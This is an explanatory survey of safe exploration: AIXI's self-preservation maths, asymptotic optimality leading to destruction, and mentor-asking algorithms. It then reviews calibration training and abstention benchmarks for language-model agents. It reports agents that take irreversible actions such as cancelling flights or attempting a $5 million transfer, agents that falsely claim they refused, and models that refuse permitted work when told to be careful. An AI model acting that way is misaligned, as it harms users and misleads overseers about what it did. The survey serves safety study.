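AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learning agent. It weighs every environment that a computer program can describe and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it shows how an agent that reasoned perfectly from experience would deal with death.

Some programs stop producing output at some point, and no general method can identify them all in advance. AIXI therefore has to include them, and as a result its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

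L = 1 − Σ ν(e|h, a)

Here ν(e|h, a) is the probability of observing e after history h and action a, and the sum runs over all observations, including rewards. If AIXI gives the two possible observations after a jump probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, it puts its chance of dying at 0.1. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a permanent state with zero reward. The agent can therefore take death into account without explicitly representing it.

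Assigning death a value of 0 can determine whether an agent avoids it. Suppose an agent earns +1 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. Living forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and dying is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 2 from every reward, it earns −1 per step. Living is then worth −10 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent takes the first chance to die. Subtracting a constant does not normally change which policy is best when an agent runs forever. It does here because the value of death stays at 0. If the designers had represented death as an explicit state and subtracted 2 at each step there too, dying would be worth −20 and the agent would prefer to live.

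Martin and colleagues prove general versions of both results for an agent that knows its environment. With non-negative rewards, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as some alternative has value. With negative rewards, it takes such an action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, since an agent that prefers death might destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also dangerous. Whether this agent avoids death depends only on where zero falls on its reward scale, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which accepted being switched off because it was uncertain what the human wanted.

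An agent that receives positive rewards can still risk death if the reward for doing so is large enough. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. One is safe and gives a reward of 1, while the other gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the agent. If rewards halve in value with each step, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. But if the risky action gave a reward of more than 3, the agent would choose it, despite an even chance of dying on the first step.

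Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability should be interpreted as death. A program that stops may have no further prediction, so the gap could represent ignorance about what comes next. Suppose the agent responds to this ignorance by assuming the worst, the lowest possible reward forever. If the lowest reward is zero, nothing changes. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so always taking the risky action is now worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. For the agent that receives −1 per step, a gap is now worth −10, the same as living, so the preference for death disappears. The same beliefs can therefore lead to opposite behaviour, depending on how the agent interprets a gap in them. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the gap tends to match the real chance of death, and add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

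### Survival makes an agent less cautious

Suppose AIXI assigns equal probability to two worlds that are identical except that one carries a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9, so the probability of that world falls from 50 per cent to 26 per cent after 10 steps and to 0.5 per cent after 50. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the dangerous world, and a dead agent cannot update its beliefs. Martin and colleagues prove that, on the path AIXI actually follows, its estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero however high the true risk is.

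The reasoning is sound for the survivors as a group. If 1,000 agents started in each world, all 1,000 in the safe world would survive 50 steps, along with about five in the dangerous one. A randomly chosen survivor therefore has a 0.5 per cent chance of being in the dangerous world. Although the agents' risk estimate is well calibrated across all survivors, the five in the dangerous world still face a 10 per cent risk at the next step and estimate it at 0.05 per cent, so they have no warning of the danger.

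An agent's experience may not change its beliefs about actions it has never tried. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent next to a cliff that it never jumps off. Its experience on solid ground is equally likely whether jumping is fatal or harmless, so its belief about jumping doesn't change. AIXI can therefore become sure that it will live forever while still believing that it could die if it acted differently. This kind of doubt is useful, but since the agent has never jumped, the doubt must come from its prior or from what it knows about other falls.

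### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Could an agent explore enough to find the best policy eventually and still stay safe? Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that in general it cannot. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as anything could from its current position:

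V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

Here h is the history so far, V* is the highest expected return still achievable, and V^π is the expected return of the agent's policy π. This standard is lenient because it ignores everything the agent has already lost, but an agent that meets it will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tried some plan nine times and then gave up on it for good. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the tenth attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot give up. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. If one of the plans has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most 37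 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.7 per cent after 500, and it continues to fall towards zero.

The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could reasonably stop exploring. For three well-known asymptotically optimal agents, the result holds even without this assumption. "Incapacitated" means that, after some point, the agent no longer encounters recognisable situations in which it could destroy itself with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues chose the word because a capable agent in the real world normally has that power. A chess program never had it, so being "incapacitated" in this sense need not be a loss for a program in a small, closed environment.

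The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen. It also doesn't predict what will happen to ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents, because they aren't guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. It shows that designers should not want this guarantee for an agent in a dangerous world. As a child, one author wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

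AIXI can also choose to stop exploring, because it is not asymptotically optimal. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives no reward at first but may start to give a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it never will. The agent should try action 1 at the beginning. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that action 1 will ever give a reward drops to about 1 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9, another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for never trying again, so the agent stops exploring and never finds out whether it was wrong about action 1.

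### When the decision rule ignores the doubt

One of the three agents in that proof uses Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling. It draws one environment from its posterior, acts as if that environment were the true one for a whole learning period, then draws again.

Critics object that acting on a world drawn at random from the agent's beliefs can be disastrous even when those beliefs are sensible. Suppose the agent gives a 5 per cent probability to a world where starting a nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. The agent will draw that world in about 5 per cent of its learning periods, and each time it will start a war if it can. If the probability stays at 5 per cent, the chance of a war within 20 periods is 64 per cent.

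The agent keeps learning and may rule out the pro-war world before drawing it, but this offers no protection in the first period. Peaceful periods may also reveal little about the effects of a war, just as walking on solid ground reveals little about jumping off a cliff.

Suppose war is worth +100 in the unlikely world and −100 in the other. An agent with the same beliefs that instead maximised expected value would never start a war, because the expected value would be 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 100 = −90. But if the agent valued war at +10,000 in the unlikely world, the expected value would be +405, so the agent would start one. An agent that represents its doubt therefore also needs a decision rule that stops it from taking an irreversible action based on a hypothesis that is probably false.

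### Delegating the doubtful actions

Kosoy's algorithm keeps posterior sampling but adds a check. At each step the agent can either act or delegate to an advisor, who acts in its place. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the advisor behaves in it, and it removes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. It draws a hypothesis and works out the best action under it, but takes that action only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take it in the same state. Otherwise it delegates.

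The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, so anything the advisor might do is safe. In the nuclear example, the agent would still draw the pro-war hypothesis in about one period in 20. But the more likely hypothesis would imply that no sound advisor starts a war, so the agent would delegate and the advisor would take a different action. The pessimistic imitator in the previous section relies on a similar rule.

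Discarding unlikely hypotheses keeps the agent from asking forever, but the agent might discard the true one. With 100 hypotheses that start out equally likely and a threshold of 0.0001, the chance of discarding the true one is at most about 1 per cent.

If the advisor also has at least some minimum probability of taking the best action, Kosoy proves that the agent comes close to the best possible performance and rarely needs to delegate. An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. As this horizon grows, average regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^¼, and the number of delegations grows only in proportion to the inverse of that quantity. Ignoring constants, this gives an average regret of 0.1 and 10 delegations for a horizon of 10,000 steps, and an average regret of 0.01 and 100 delegations for a horizon of 100 million steps. But the constants are large. One of them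 grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even with that factor alone, the proof would guarantee nothing about regret for horizons shorter than about a trillion steps. The agent may do much better in practice than the proof guarantees.

Cohen and colleagues propose a related agent, Mentee, which can handle any computable environment. It explores only by handing control to a mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. They tested an approximate version on grids of 100 squares, where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor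 and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred on about 7 per cent of steps. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe, because it can still generalise badly and walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

### Why asking only occasionally can fail

Kosoy's agent and Mentee both need a posterior over environments, which is usually too hard to compute. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use one in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of survival. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in real life one sees only whether a disaster happened. Its regret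 is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

Plaut and colleagues want the agent's total extra risk to approach zero as the number of steps grows, and they want the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero too. This is stricter than the usual goal in learning theory, which counts an agent as doing well if its error rate falls. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million meets the usual goal, but its total number of mistakes is still growing, which matters if each one is a car crash.

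Without further assumptions about the mentor's policy, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is very slightly dangerous, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in any other.

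Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. No single action is very dangerous, and the agent could survive by asking once in every section.

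### Acting only near familiar ground

The impossibility result depends on a mentor whose policy can switch back and forth without limit. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the class can assign every possible combination of two actions. For example, the class of rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1. For a single obstacle, some rules result in braking and others don't. For obstacles at 10 and 20 metres, no rule results in braking for the far one but not the near one, so the class can't produce every combination for two inputs.

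The result holds if the policy class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places. It also holds for inputs that an adversary chooses freely, if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. These are standard conditions for learning when catastrophe is impossible. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn that class when mistakes are catastrophic, provided that it can ask for help.

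They also need an assumption they call local generalisation, which says that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π is the mentor's policy, x is the current input and x′ is another input. L limits how quickly the risk can grow with the distance between x and x′.

The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on the prediction, the agent looks for the nearest earlier input where it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If that input is close enough, the agent acts, and otherwise it asks. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. If L is 0.5 per metre and the agent acts only within 2 centimetres of an earlier case, a wrong action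 adds at most 1 percentage point of risk. As the time horizon grows, the algorithm uses a smaller distance so that the total extra risk shrinks.

An agent might avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to environments where the agent also has to earn reward, can never reset and may never see the same state twice. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and acts independently, so an agent that falls into a trap cannot count as successful. They prove that the algorithm's average reward approaches the mentor's. Roughly speaking, one irreversible mistake can lose the agent up to one point of reward on each of T steps, so if the total chance of such a mistake is R, the expected loss is about T × R. The average loss per step is therefore about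 R, which shrinks as T grows.

Kosoy's guarantee is stronger in one respect, because the agent can approach the best possible performance even if its advisor is mediocre. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will match its mentor. But Kosoy assumes a finite number of states, so the agent could in principle ask the advisor about every state.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

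The guarantee weakens quickly as states take more dimensions to describe. In the 2025 version, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. The table leaves out constants, so it shows only how the bound scales.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, 1 million steps | Share of steps with a question, 1 trillion steps |
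|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 2 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10 | 53 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 100 | 93 per cent | 87 per cent |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good encoding might need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start would considerably reduce the number of questions.

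The agent also needs exact distances between situations to know which are similar, though it doesn't need to know L or the best way to encode a state. The researchers compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. No such detector exists, and the ones that Sedlmeier and colleagues tested in CoinRun were only modestly better than chance. Measuring distance by an agent's own learned features could also fail. If those features leave out the coin, a level with the coin in a new place looks familiar, so the agent doesn't ask.

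In a medical example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good encoding would have to place the two spots far apart. But building that encoding requires knowing about the jump, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation lacks that kind of knowledge.

The need for a mentor is an equally demanding requirement. Kosoy's advisor must never make a fatal choice. If a human advisor made one in 10,000 times, an agent that asked 1,000 times would have a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster from the answers alone. The agent might also come to treat the fatal action as safe, since it judges safety by what the advisor might do. Hesitation can break the assumption too, because in an emergency such as a building fire, an advisor who stops to think loses long-term value when the delay costs lives. Plaut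 and colleagues allow an imperfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will be about as safe as that mentor. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI for high-stakes tasks that have no reliably safe mentor.

People may also give poor answers about things they understand. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that one of Kosoy's later schemes still needs humans to behave well, for instance by giving well-calibrated estimates of success. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned the basic version of the game Kangaroo well on its own, but did much worse after being given the harmless-looking advice to go up whenever it was on a ladder. In a block-stacking task, by contrast, asking an expert about the specific situations causing problems improved learning. This fits the argument that an agent should ask for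 help when it is uncertain, though neither task involved an irreversible disaster.

Having an agent explore only by copying a mentor has one advantage over letting a person veto its bad actions. Cohen and colleagues argue that people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because these are too complicated or strange to occur to them. A supervisor might not recognise the danger of such a sequence and so fail to block it, but an agent copying a mentor would be unlikely to try it while exploring.

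An agent without a mentor could still learn from accidents that are bad but not fatal. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful with food after serious food poisoning. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. Such accidents would also give AIXI the evidence it lacks in a world where every accident is fatal. Neither of Plaut and colleagues' models includes them, because the agent in both learns only from the mentor's answers.

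## Confidence and abstention in language-model agents

Reinforcement learning can train a language model to state its confidence in an answer. The stated figures can be fairly accurate on questions like those in training, but they are less accurate on others. An agent that uses tools also needs to refrain from acting when acting would be a mistake. Models tested in early 2026 often acted anyway, even after reading the information that should have stopped them.

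### A reward for honest confidence

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model with a 10 per cent chance of guessing right gets 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Any confidence it states has no effect on the reward, so training doesn't favour reporting 60 per cent over 100.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) propose a reward that depends on the stated confidence too. With their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question, answers it, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

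R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. The table shows what a model earns if its answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
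| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

If p is the true chance of being right and q is the confidence the model reports, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove this and extend it to other scoring rules with a bounded penalty.

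Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with 60 per cent confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty can also favour deliberately wrong answers, because that penalty has no upper limit. Even with the reward for correctness included, the honest answer would average −0.07, while the deliberately wrong answer would score zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives general conditions that rule out this strategy.

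RLCR doesn't reward refusing to answer, though. An answer with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, while a refusal that counts as wrong earns at most 0. The model therefore learns to give such answers with low stated confidence, and a person or another program has to decide what to do with them.

### Results inside and outside the training tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

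| Test | Measure | Before training | Trained on correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | Accuracy | 39.7 per cent | 63.0 per cent | 62.1 per cent |
| Similar questions | Calibration error (ECE) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Similar questions | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Accuracy | 53.3 per cent | 53.9 per cent | 56.2 per cent |
| Six other sets | Calibration error (ECE) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
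| Six other sets | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness alone got 37 per cent of the similar questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect if its stated confidence was nearly always 100 per cent. Its AUROC of 0.50 means that its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR improved both measures with little or no loss of accuracy. But on the other question sets, the RLCR model's stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points.

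Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on five other datasets. A separate classifier trained to spot wrong answers had a higher AUROC than RLCR on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67) but a lower one elsewhere (0.55 against 0.60).

The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the two-paragraph questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. But on unfamiliar kinds of question, the confidence it gave to incompatible answers still often added up to more than 100 per cent.

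### Training reasoning and confidence separately

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so it can discourage good reasoning. Suppose a model samples three responses to a problem. Two are right, with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, and one is wrong, with a confidence of 0. Their rewards are 0.99, 0.19 and 0, averaging 0.39. The second response is right, but its reward is below average, so GRPO makes all of it less likely, including the correct reasoning.

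Ma and colleagues avoid this with DCPO, which calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the stated confidence and applies each only to its own tokens. In the example, DCPO would encourage the second response's reasoning and discourage only its stated confidence. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO reached 60.8 per cent accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5 per cent and 0.139 with RLCR. Plain GRPO reached 60.4 per cent accuracy, so DCPO improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

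Ma and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, updates that make an overconfident model more accurate conflict with updates that improve its calibration. This result is compatible with the proof for RLCR, which identifies the best policy but doesn't show that training will reach it.

DCPO's target for the stated confidence is a weighted average of whether the response was right (1 or 0) and the fraction of responses in its group that were right. The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target, so reporting the true chance of being right does not always minimise it. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time, can't distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones, and is trained with both parts of the target weighted equally. The target is then 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, and the model minimises its average penalty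 by always reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6. In the experiments, DCPO still made the model much less overconfident than GRPO did.

Both methods have another limitation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model trained this way learns only from confidence values it already produces. A model that reports 95 per cent nearly every time will rarely try 40 per cent. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

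### What a single number leaves out

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't distinguish chance from ignorance. Suppose an agent states 60 per cent confidence that a payment will reach a customer. If its doubt comes from a payment system that fails at random four times in ten, looking up more information won't help. But if it doesn't know which of two accounts belongs to the customer, a single lookup could settle the matter.

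The confidence figure also depends on what counts as right. In the earlier backup example, a reviewer gave high ratings to any message that reported success. An agent trained on those ratings could report 99 per cent confidence in a false message and be perfectly calibrated, because the reviewer would approve it 99 times in 100. Such confidence can reveal mistaken actions, but not harmful actions that are rewarded.

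Nor does it reflect how much damage a mistake would do. If an action gains G when it is right and loses L when it is wrong, the agent should act only if its probability of being right is above

L/(G + L)

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for being right. If it loses 1 point for a mistake in renaming a file, it needs to be more than 50 per cent sure before acting. If it loses 99 points for deleting the wrong file, it needs to be more than 99 per cent sure. A model whose stated confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average can't reliably tell whether it has reached the second threshold. RLCR also trains the model to state its confidence after the answer, whereas an agent needs that estimate before each important action.

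Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, estimate the consequences of an action directly by training a small separate model. For each type of next step (asking the user, searching, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one), the model predicts the chance of success, the cost, and the risk of an unauthorised irreversible action. To collect training data, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted type of step, which gave 3,115 outcomes. The overall benchmark score improved by at most 0.0575. They tried each type of step only once at each decision point, so luck affected some of the outcomes. Their way of collecting data also requires a simulation, because nobody can copy the real world.

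### Comparing sampled answers

Agreement between a model's sampled answers, measured by answer entropy, can also indicate confidence. This method requires no special training, but generating ten responses takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and reinforcement learning tends to make agreement a less reliable indicator.

Stated confidence can reveal uncertainty that agreement between samples misses. A model might answer "Lyon" ten times out of ten but report only 40 per cent confidence each time. The two measures can also be combined. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. For an agent, the samples would have to be proposed actions, because an action such as cancelling a booking can't be repeated for each sample.

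### Do agents know when not to act?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents abstain when they should. The benchmark, published in July, has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and abstain in the other. For example, an agent might have to check that a document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the task where it should abstain, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

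An agent can have eight kinds of reason to abstain. Five are visible before it starts: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, contradictory instructions, high stakes, and the lack of a necessary tool. The other three emerge during the task: a tool failure, conflicting evidence, and a newly discovered risk. To abstain correctly, an agent must avoid the critical action and either say that it is refusing or ask for clarification.

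The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can't exceed 25 per cent. The researchers tested 17 models, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to models new in spring 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, at 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. The average was 45.7 per cent.

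On average, models acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act but abstained correctly in only 59.1 per cent of the others. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average paired accuracy of 28 per cent, and a missing tool was the easiest, at 67 per cent. The models were hardly more cautious when a task would change something, refusing in 63 per cent of such tasks and in 62 per cent of those that only required a report.

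Skill at completing tasks did not predict skill at abstaining. Within each model, the correlation between completing one task in a pair and abstaining correctly on the other averaged −0.10, where 0 means no relationship. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained better than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but abstained less well. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, likewise finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability.

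Some agents noticed the problem too late. In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel and rebook a flight, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out, leaving the user without a flight. In 2.6 per cent of the runs that called for abstention, agents took the critical action and then claimed to have refused. Three models also tried to transfer $5 million, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

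Agents that failed to stop usually had the information they needed. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent. In these cases, a better estimate of uncertainty would help only if it also changed what the agent did next.

The results have some limits because each model attempted each task once, and language models wrote the tasks and judged the replies. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94 and 98 per cent of them as well designed.

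### Results on newer models

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for several models released after AgentAbstain, using 60 new pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version that the agent can complete and one that it can't. The researchers also developed an improved harness, meaning the instructions, memory, tools and control code around a model. They built it using failures by a low-cost model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then applied it unchanged to 19 others. The harness makes the agent compare evidence from several sources, check constraints together, and confirm that it has permission before important actions.

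| Model | Abstained correctly, basic harness | Paired success, basic harness | Abstained correctly, improved harness | Paired success, improved harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7 per cent | 70.0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 80.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.7 per cent | 48.3 per cent | 83.3 per cent | 70.0 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0 per cent | 38.3 per cent | 76.7 per cent | 61.7 per cent |
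| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3 per cent | 35.0 per cent | 70.0 per cent | 48.3 per cent |

These scores aren't comparable with those from AgentAbstain, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 59.5 per cent. But on the same 60 pairs, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high as Gemini, so the best newer model is clearly better at this. Claude Opus 5, also newer, was only slightly ahead of Gemini. The improved harness raised correct abstention by an average of 15.3 percentage points across the 19 other models, but it also roughly doubled the typical cost of running a model.

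*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a November experiment on what information newer models need before they hesitate to act. The researchers gave agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations matched that name. They varied what the search tool returned and compared 36 earlier models with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

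| What the search returned | Earlier models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20 per cent | 0 per cent |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54 per cent | 0 per cent |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79 per cent | 3 to 14 per cent |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79 per cent | 93 to 100 per cent |

When the search returned a count of two, the newest models always opened the second reservation and then never cancelled either one. Many earlier models cancelled the one they could see, although most could report the count correctly when asked. Acting is not a fault in the model when the tool gives it no reason to suspect a second reservation.

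Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can overcome this limit by reasoning more. If every lookup returns the same results whether one record matches or two, an agent must be equally likely to act without asking in both cases. It can always ask, but it can't ask only when two records match.

### Pausing when a precondition is missing

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, June 2026) argues that developers train and evaluate agents in ways that reward going ahead without the necessary information or permission. The paper calls this "compliance bias". For example, some benchmarks grade only the final state of a database, so an agent that guesses a missing record number correctly gets the same score as one that checked. An agent that stops to ask may run out of steps and score nothing.

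Their remedy, "informed abstention", doesn't depend on how confident the model is. Before a tool runs, separate code checks whether the requirements for that operation have been met. The framework covers three kinds of gap:

| Gap | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: required information is missing | A bonus for "Sarah" when two employees have that name | Ask for the missing detail |
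| Verification: the agent can't confirm the state of a system | A server that may not have restarted | Make a limited check, then hand over to a person if it fails |
| Authority: nobody has approved this particular action | A $5,000 bonus without explicit approval | Describe the action and ask for approval |

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea with seven models on 144 scenarios in personnel management and computer operations. The agent was supposed to pause in the 120 hazardous scenarios and had everything it needed in the 24 safe ones. They compared agents told to proceed without delay, agents told to be careful, and agents with checks built into the code. The ranges below cover the seven models.

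| Condition | Hazardous scenarios blocked | Safe scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Told to proceed without delay | 51 to 80 per cent | 25 to 92 per cent |
| Told to be careful | 63 to 83 per cent | 4 to 83 per cent |
| Checks in the code | 87.5 to 91 per cent | 75 to 92 per cent |

Instructions alone made some models refuse almost everything. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 safe scenarios when told not to delay, but only one when told to be careful, even though the user had already given permission. Luo and colleagues found a milder effect when they told GPT-5.6 Luna to abstain where appropriate. The model abstained correctly more often, but completed fewer of the tasks that could be done.

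With the checks in place, all seven models blocked a similar share of the hazardous scenarios. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian explain that in the remaining cases the agents stopped without calling a tool, so the checks never ran. The figures may therefore understate how often the agents avoided harm. The comparison with the first group also somewhat overstates the benefit of the checks, because telling an agent not to delay encourages it to act.

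### Written checks and internal doubt

These results show how well the checks work on the gaps they were designed for. The researchers used the same three categories to design the checks and the scenarios, and expanded the scenarios from only 24 originals. In the AgentAbstain task with conflicting dates, the request has all its details and the user has approved the work, so a simple check for missing information or permission would find nothing wrong. To design a check that catches the conflict, someone would have to foresee that the two sources might disagree.

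Written checks can also require judgement. A program can easily detect an empty field, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use a second language model to decide whether the user has approved an action. That model can also make mistakes, although it is harder to mislead because it doesn't see the agent's reasoning. *POLAR* (2026) describes a check that blocks a tool call if there is no acceptable way to undo it. Average rewards rose for four of the six airline-booking agents in its tests, but someone has to describe each new set of tools before the check works.

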